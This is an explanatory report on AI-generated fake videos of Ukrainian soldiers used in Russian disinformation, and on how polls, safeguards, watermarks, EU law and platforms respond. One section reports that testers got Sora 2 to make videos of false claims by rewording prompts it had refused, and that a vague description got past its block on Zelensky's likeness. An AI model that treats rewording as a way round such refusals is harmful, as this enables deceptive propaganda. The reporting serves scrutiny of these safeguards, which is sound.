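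The polls also reach few soldiers, the most important audience in Sensity's account, because few people at the front are free to answer a telephone survey. KIIS doesn't interview Ukrainians who left the country after the invasion either, and Sensity counts them among the targets. But polls are better evidence of the public mood than the comments under a video. Dengi.ua's *Trust in Zelenskyy Has Declined, but Ukrainians Do Not Support Elections* reports that KIIS warned in August that public opinion often differs from the much more emotional discussions on social media.

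### Soldiers who leave their units

Desertion would be the most serious effect, and it is common in Ukraine. Between the start of the full-scale invasion and September 2025, prosecutors opened nearly 290,000 criminal cases, mostly for absence without leave and the rest for desertion, which Ukrainian law defines as leaving with no intention of returning. The number of cases differs from the number of missing soldiers because many soldiers come back and some leave more than once. In January 2026 the incoming defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

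The timing suggests that the videos are not a main cause of desertion. The Financial Times reported that prosecutors opened about 60,000 desertion cases in the first ten months of 2024, almost twice as many as in the previous two years together. That was a year before Sora 2 and the clips of crying conscripts appeared. Later videos could still have added to the problem.

The soldiers who left their units had their own reasons. Many had fought for years with little rest and no fixed date for going home, and some left bad commanders to join a different unit. The AI-generated soldiers in the videos make the same complaints, presumably because the people who make the videos know the complaints are real.

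### Why real grievances hide the videos' effect

Mobilisation is unpopular regardless of what people see on TikTok. The Ukrainian analytical portal Slovo i Dilo surveyed 1,200 people online in July and August 2026, and 69% rated the work of the army's recruitment centres negatively, according to Dengi.ua's *Мобілізація на тлі війни* (2026). If the war lasted another three years, 16% of civilians would be ready to join the army and 53% would not. For a ten-year war, 13.5% would be ready. Serving soldiers were about evenly split on whether to continue, but they made up only 4% of the sample, or about 48 people.

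In Kyiv only 6.3% were ready to serve under the three-year scenario, the lowest figure the article gives for any region. Yet in the KIIS survey from the same weeks, 69% of people in Kyiv were ready to endure the war as long as necessary, more than in the other regions with comparable figures. Many people evidently want Ukraine to keep fighting but don't want to fight themselves. A video that put men off enlisting could therefore do damage without changing how people answer KIIS's question about endurance.

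Grievances also make it hard to tell cause from effect. A man who is afraid of the draft is more likely to watch a video of a weeping conscript to the end, and TikTok will then show him more like it. If a survey found that people who see many such videos trust the army less, the videos might have lowered their trust, they might see more of the videos because they already distrusted the army, or both might be true of the same person.

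The effect of the fakes is difficult to separate from that of everything else viewers see. Real videos of recruitment officers dragging men into vans circulate on the same platforms, and CEDEM's study of Telegram and TikTok found that most harmful posts used true information out of context. A fake about forced mobilisation could strengthen the impression left by real footage, or weaken it if viewers who spot the fake start to suspect that the real videos are propaganda too.

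### The Kremlin's own record

Lyndell judged in The Insider that the Kremlin team behind Doppelgänger has failed more often than it has succeeded. Her judgement isn't a measurement, but it has some credibility because she had seen the team's internal correspondence.

One of the successes was the story of Zelensky's yacht, although it is uncertain how much Doppelgänger contributed to that success. Within weeks of the story's publication in late 2023, Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it. JD Vance, then a senator, had also asked on a podcast why Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy "a bigger yacht". Congress was then deciding whether to send Ukraine more aid.

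Polls would miss this effect. A story can matter if it reaches a few hundred people who vote on weapons, even if the public ignores it. But Vance opposed the aid long before he heard the yacht story, so it may have given him something to say on a podcast without changing his vote. The story also made a specific accusation that a politician could repeat, which makes it much easier to use than an anonymous soldier saying he doesn't want to die.

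### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. They argued that a false denial becomes more plausible as the public learns what the technology can do, so educating people about deepfakes can help liars.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such lies work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician and then read an invented response from him. If he called the story misinformation, he kept more support than if he apologised or said nothing. This claim worked when participants had read about the scandal but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. It didn't lower their general trust in the media.

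This is evidence against the Center's fear that people will dismiss any truth as a deepfake, because video was the kind of evidence the false denials didn't work against. But the researchers ran the experiments before realistic text-to-video models were widely available. Americans who have since watched hundreds of AI clips might find such denials easier to accept, so the experiments need repeating.

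In a newer test, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a real video was a deepfake. The false label reduced the share who relied on the real bribe video from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the 2024 experiment with the vegan influencer, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the label had no statistically significant effect on whether people thought the video was fake. A false label can therefore discredit real footage, but not reliably, and even in the bribe experiment most people still relied on the video.

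The best evidence from this war is the University College Cork study of nearly 5,000 tweets from 2022, by John Twomey and colleagues. Much of the misinformation they found came from people who called real media deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes.

The study shows that people were already rejecting real footage when there were very few deepfakes of the war. It can't show how common this was, because the researchers selected tweets that mentioned deepfakes, and someone who believed a real video would have had no reason to mention them. The tweets also don't show whether the people who wrote them sincerely doubted the footage or just wanted to discredit the other side.

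People have also dismissed genuine images from other wars as AI-generated. In October 2023, the Israeli government published a photograph of a burned body after the Hamas attack, and a free online detector classified it as AI-generated. Users spread the result as proof of a hoax, although 404 Media reported that the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that AI had made the picture. Detectors that wrongly flag even a few percent of real videos will produce many more false results that people can cite as proof of fakery.

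Public figures have noticed that calling a video AI-generated can be a useful excuse. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, although his press team had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI", AP reported.

For Russia, the excuse that real footage is AI-generated would be most valuable against evidence of war crimes. It would probably work better on the public than in court. Investigators can examine the original file, question the person who filmed it and compare the scene with satellite images, while someone scrolling through X has only the clip and a stranger's claim that it is fake. Russia also denied atrocities long before generative AI. In 2022 its officials called the killings in Bucha a staged provocation, a claim that didn't depend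 on deepfakes. AI gives them another explanation, but it would be hard to show that people who now dismiss evidence as AI would otherwise have accepted it.

Ukrainian officials can also use the liar's dividend. So many videos of Russian flags in Ukrainian villages have been fake that an official could plausibly dismiss a genuine one and hide the loss of a village for a few days. An officer could likewise dismiss a genuine video of a soldier complaining about food.

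### Does the alarm itself feed distrust?

Chesney and Citron argue that awareness of deepfakes makes false denials more plausible. If they are right, Sensity and the Center could add to the confusion that the Center says Russia wants by announcing that more than 1,000 fakes are in circulation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In the bribe experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist lowered people's belief in the official's guilt even when the video was real, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning didn't significantly affect whether they thought the video was a deepfake, but it made them less willing to rely on it. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. Spearing and colleagues similarly conclude that general warnings in earlier research did little to help people spot deepfakes and often reduced trust in all content.

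The case for warning people is still fairly strong. The same general warning lowered belief in the fake video's confession by 1.41 points, about twice the drop for the real one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and could be chance. Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because an anonymous clip from the front deserves less belief now than it did in 2021. A viewer who doubts all such clips will be wrong less often than one who believes them all. If officials gave no warning, the fakes would still circulate and people would be unprepared for them.

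Warning people about a particular video is an alternative to both general alarm and silence. Such a warning roughly halved the influence of the fake bribe confession, and it gives people no reason to doubt other footage as long as the label is correct. DW gave this kind of warning when it identified the clip of the crying conscript and showed whose face was on it. The figure of more than 1,000 videos works more like a general warning. Ukrainians can learn from it that many videos of their soldiers are fake, but without a public list of the clips, it doesn't help them work out which ones.

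## What have platforms, AI companies and governments done about it?

AI companies have banned deceptive videos, platforms have deleted many of the clips and some accounts, and since August 2026 EU law has required companies to mark AI-generated video. New videos still keep appearing. TikTok took down the videos of crying soldiers that journalists found, but some had already drawn millions of views, and copies stayed up on X and Facebook.

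### What Sora 2 refused to make

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 as a free iPhone app, and people downloaded it a million times in five days. Its rules barred graphic violence, extremist material, deception, and videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear.

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested these rules for NewsGuard two weeks after the release. They prompted Sora to make videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online, and it produced 11 on the first attempt. When it refused, they tried up to two other wordings, which brought the total to 16, or 80%. A video usually took less than five minutes. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about election fraud in Moldova.

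With only twenty claims, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The test also left out six claims about named officials, which Sora's rules covered most strictly, so Sora would probably have refused a larger share of false claims in general than it did in the test. But the soldier videos rarely show a named official, and the rule that protected Zelensky's likeness didn't apply to invented soldiers.

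The rules also failed to block some content they covered. Sora blocked prompts with Zelensky's name, but on 10 October a vaguer description produced men who resembled him, in military-style clothes outside a large villa. The same prompt no longer worked on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem within days. But weeks later, the faces of Russian streamers appeared in the soldier clips. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray* also describes a clip with Sora's watermark in which a Ukrainian soldier appears to be shot in the head, despite the ban on graphic violence.

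OpenAI told NBC that its systems block such content before it reaches the Sora feed, as Scroll.media also reports. That protects people who watch videos in Sora's app. But the soldier clips spread on TikTok and other platforms, where OpenAI doesn't control the feed, so for these clips it matters more whether Sora generates the video at all.

OpenAI allowed "cinematic action", and a film-maker might have a good reason to ask for a weeping soldier in a trench. A better rule would be hard to write because the request looks the same whether the clip ends up in a drama or on a page that presents it as news. OpenAI could have refused every request for surrendering soldiers in the uniform of an army currently at war. That would probably have stopped many of the clips, but it would also have somewhat restricted film-makers and satirists.

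### Did closing Sora help?

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April and gives 24 September as the end date for the API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the Sora 2 models for removal on the same date and names no replacement.

OpenAI seems to have closed Sora for business reasons. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that downloads had also fallen 45% by January and that a licensing deal with Disney had collapsed. The closure may not be permanent, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan to bring the model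 back.

Russian sources began posting AI-altered flag-raising videos in large numbers in June, after the Sora app had closed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, detection software traced the videos it confirmed as AI-altered to Sora and ByteDance's Seedance. Sora's API was due to run until September, which may explain why Sora videos kept appearing. The fakes continued into the autumn, and the suspect clip from Druzhkivka appeared seven weeks after the API was due to close.

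The institute expects the closure to push Russian sources towards Seedance or other models, possibly including some that the Russian government develops itself. This forecast is plausible, but the software results don't show that anyone switched, because Seedance was already in use while Sora's API was running.

ByteDance, which also owns TikTok, added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 in March. The model now blocks uploads that contain real faces, and its videos carry visible and invisible marks. The face block should make it harder to put a streamer's face on a soldier. It doesn't stop users from generating a soldier from a written description, and it does little to stop them from adding a flag to footage of an empty village.

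The block may also depend on where a customer gets the model. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the block as working through CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, and notes that outside companies also sell access to the model, one of them for $0.30 per second of video. At that price, a thousand ten-second clips cost $3,000, which might deter a hobbyist used to a free app but would be negligible for a state contractor.

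Stricter rules at one company can also send users to another. Mosolova reported for the BBC in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* that smaller apps competed with Sora by cutting prices or leaving out safety measures such as watermarks. Rules at the biggest companies are probably still worth having, because many people who make these videos may not bother to look for a laxer app. At least half of the clips NBC collected still had a Sora logo, which suggests that many makers used the easiest tool available and took little care to hide it.

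Sora's closure could also destroy evidence. OpenAI told NewsGuard that its internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. Combined with account records, those tools might show who made the videos of crying soldiers. But OpenAI said in its closure notice that it will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. It may have kept records of accounts it investigated for abuse.

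### Do watermarks and labels reach the viewer?

A generator can mark a video in several ways. A visible watermark is a logo in the picture, while an invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that only software can find. Provenance data is a record, stored in the file, of the program that made the video. C2PA, the main industry standard for these records, uses a cryptographic signature so that software can check whether anyone has altered them. Sora added a moving logo and C2PA data to its downloads, and Seedance 2.0 adds an invisible watermark as well.

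Viewers can overlook even a visible watermark. In October 2025, three Sora videos that appeared to show police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters in the United States drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. The videos still carried the Sora logo, but many users seemed to think they were real. Someone who has never heard of Sora may assume the name belongs to a news agency or the person who filmed the scene.

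Video makers also hide visible marks, as they did on some of NBC's clips. Those clips can't be used to estimate how often a mark survives reposting, because some of the ones without a logo may have come from other generators.

Chatbots are little help in identifying Sora videos once the logo is gone. NewsGuard showed unmarked Sora videos to three chatbots and asked about them. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT did this poorly even though its maker, OpenAI, also made Sora.

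Provenance data only helps viewers if a platform reads it and shows it to them, and it can get lost when the platform processes an upload. Missing data also doesn't prove that a video is AI-generated. Most phones have never added provenance data, so a real video from a soldier at the front will usually lack it too. ByteDance says it designed its invisible watermark to survive sharing and editing. If that works, it would be most useful on TikTok, where ByteDance could check every upload for marks from its own model.

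TikTok and YouTube both have their own "AI-generated" tag for realistic footage. But the tag isn't part of the video, so copies posted to Facebook or Telegram don't carry it.

### What does EU law require?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two duties that could apply to these videos. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

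The EU changed the schedule shortly before that date. Its amending law, the Digital Omnibus, passed the European Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the law made one exception for Article 50, giving generators already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the new obligations on the day of that deadline. The marking duty has applied to older generators for only a few days, so it is too early to look for results.

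Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. That should matter to OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, which all want European customers, but much less to a small app with no business in Europe. The disclosure duty will do even less to stop these videos, because people who fake a weeping soldier to deceive viewers won't disclose that the video is fake.

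The law also came too late to cover the videos Sensity AI had counted for the April announcement. The law firm Cobalt notes that companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends it where possible. The marking duty never applied to Sora's API, which was due to close ten weeks before the December deadline. OpenAI was already doing much of what the law now requires when the videos of crying soldiers appeared, which is a reason to expect only modest results from marking alone.

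### What did the platforms remove?

TikTok removed every clip in NBC's sample that had a TikTok username attached. A spokesperson said that, as of June 2025, more than 99% of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed was taken down before anyone reported it, and more than 90% before anyone watched it.

These percentages are less reassuring than they sound because they cover only the videos that TikTok removed, not the fakes that stayed up. They also count videos rather than views. Suppose TikTok removes 100 clips, of which 90 have no views, nine have 1,000 each and one has two million. It could truthfully report that it removed 90% before anyone saw them, although the clips had just over two million views in total. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that one of the accounts TikTok deleted after Agence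 France-Presse asked about it had over 300,000 likes and several million views.

YouTube removed one channel after NBC reported it but left two other videos up with an AI label, because they didn't break its rules. YouTube prohibits deceptive AI videos, so it presumably decided that a labelled clip no longer deceives. This is reasonable if viewers notice the label and understand it. It also avoids having a platform decide which opinions about the war people may hear. But anyone can copy the clip and post it elsewhere without the label.

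Those copies are the weakest point. X and Facebook, where reposts of the soldier clips stayed up, didn't answer NBC's questions.

TikTok also told the BBC that it had taken down more than 75 covert influence operations in 2025. Removing an operation could be more useful than deleting individual clips, because an operation that loses all its accounts has to start again without followers. However, the total covers every country, and the operations could vary widely in size.

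In late December 2025, AI-generated videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the EU went viral on TikTok. The Polish government's spokesman, Adam Szłapka, called them Russian disinformation and pointed to Russian syntax in the speech. Poland asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok, which removed the clips and the accounts behind them.

The European Commission can act under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on very large platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching the act's transparency rules, and a month later it extended an investigation to X's recommendation systems, as Vlahčević Lisinski reports. The fine is weak evidence that the act reduces fake videos, because X wasn't fined for spreading them. An order to change how X recommends posts could do more to reduce them.

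Telegram is outside the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act because the EU doesn't class it as a very large platform. It hasn't signed the EU's disinformation code and gives users no way to report disinformation. CEDEM found that Telegram blocks some sanctioned Russian channels only partly and others not at all, and that duplicates carry the same content under altered names. Many of the soldier videos start on Telegram or arrive there after TikTok has deleted them. Candidate countries in the Western Balkans don't have to apply the act, and a Serbian tabloid was among the outlets that spread the surrender clips.

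Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't list disinformation as a harm, but it requires platforms to remove material they can prove to be foreign influence. For most of the videos of anonymous soldiers, nobody has publicly proved who made them. A rule against presenting invented people as real would be easier to apply, since platforms could enforce it without knowing who made a video.

### Warnings and blocking requests in Ukraine

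The Center regularly warns the public about new fakes. It recently rejected a clip in which soldiers supposedly from Ukraine's 81st Airmobile Brigade surrendered and raised a Russian flag in Pyskunivka. UNITED24 Media reports that the Center said AI had generated the soldiers' address. This is consistent with what detection software found in footage from the village.

Some corrections come quickly. ArmyInform published an article about the AI-generated soldier in Bilyi Kolodyaz on 28 July, one day after the blogger Divgen posted the clip. The OECD entry that cites the Center's findings on the fake surrenders near Pokrovsk is dated 4 November 2025. The next day, a post on X still presented such clips as proof that thousands of soldiers were surrendering.

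A correction that takes five days can miss most of the discussion of a false story. The Center debunked the story about the apartment in Dubai within five days, but by then the Social Design Agency was already reporting more than 10 million views. Researchers at Clemson University told the BBC that each false story Storm-1516 released about Zelensky made up about 7.5% of all discussion of him on X over the following week.

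Corrections in Ukrainian also do little for viewers in Bulgaria. The video of the crying conscript was still circulating there a year after DW had identified the face in it, so a Bulgarian fact-checker had to debunk it again.

Warning people in advance avoids the delay, but the effect depends on how specific the warning is. In the experiment with the fake bribe, a warning about that particular video worked better than a general warning, which also made people trust the real version less. The Center's warning about street interviews, relayed by Ukrinform, falls between the two because it describes a whole format. It might help viewers recognise a fake the Center hasn't seen yet, but it might also lead them to dismiss a real interview with a passer-by who is tired of the war.

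Ukrainians also ask platforms to block whole channels. The Ukrainian Center for Security and Cooperation, which is separate from the Center for Countering Disinformation, monitored posts about mobilisation, recruitment and absence without leave from 1 February to 15 March 2026. korabelov.info's *Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters* gives the results:

- The monitors found 2.5 million mentions of these subjects. They attributed much of the negative material to bot farms, paid authors and AI content.
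- At least 159 channels and pages on Facebook, Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram became the subject of blocking requests.
- By the time of the study, platforms had removed or blocked 29 pages and three posts.
- The blocked pages and posts had a combined audience of more than 960,000 and over 138 million views.

The platforms had acted on about 18% of the pages. They may have rejected the other requests or not reached them yet. The view counts suggest that some of the blocked pages were large, but they include all views from before the block. It isn't clear how much of this material was AI-generated.

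### Could blocking silence real soldiers?

Ukrainians have real grievances about mobilisation, recruitment officers and corruption, and the fakes often cover the same subjects. If officials pick pages to block by subject, they will catch some genuine critics. The study's public summary doesn't describe how the 159 pages were chosen, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. Blocking a whole page because of one fake also removes any real videos on it.

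Official advice can have a similar effect. korabelov.info lists an earlier story in which a recruitment office urged people not to watch or share certain videos of "busification", Ukrainian slang for officers forcing men into minibuses. Even if the office meant only fakes, most viewers can't tell them from the real footage that also circulates. People who follow the advice may avoid both and miss evidence of actual abuse.

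Supporters of blocking can reply that Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and that a page run by impostors deceives its followers whatever it posts. They can also point out that the platforms make the final decision. The 18% figure partly supports that point, since the platforms evidently don't grant every request at once.

A rule against invented people and false identities would answer much of the objection. It would let a real soldier say that his commander is incompetent but prohibit an AI-generated soldier from saying so. CEDEM found that most of the harmful material used true information out of context, so the rule would leave a lot of it online. That seems acceptable, because the alternative is to let officials remove true statements because they are bad for morale.

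### Can removal keep up?

Platforms are likely to be unable to keep up with the number of videos. If a clip takes five minutes to generate, one person can make nearly a hundred in a working day. A moderator has to find each one and decide whether it is fake, and detection software often gets that wrong. Mosolova points out that even a legal duty to remove foreign influence often works too slowly, because videos can go viral within hours.

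They don't need to catch every clip, though, because a few popular ones get most of the views, as they did for @fantomoko. TikTok can see a clip taking off before anyone else. It could hold any war video from a new account at, say, 10,000 views until a person had checked it. Moderators would then review a handful of clips from such an account instead of dozens. Once they had confirmed a fake, software could search new uploads for copies.

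This would work best on platforms that rely on recommendations. It wouldn't help much on Telegram, where people mostly follow channels they have chosen. It would also delay real footage from soldiers with new accounts. A check that took an hour would do them little harm, but a week's delay could keep people from seeing a genuine complaint.
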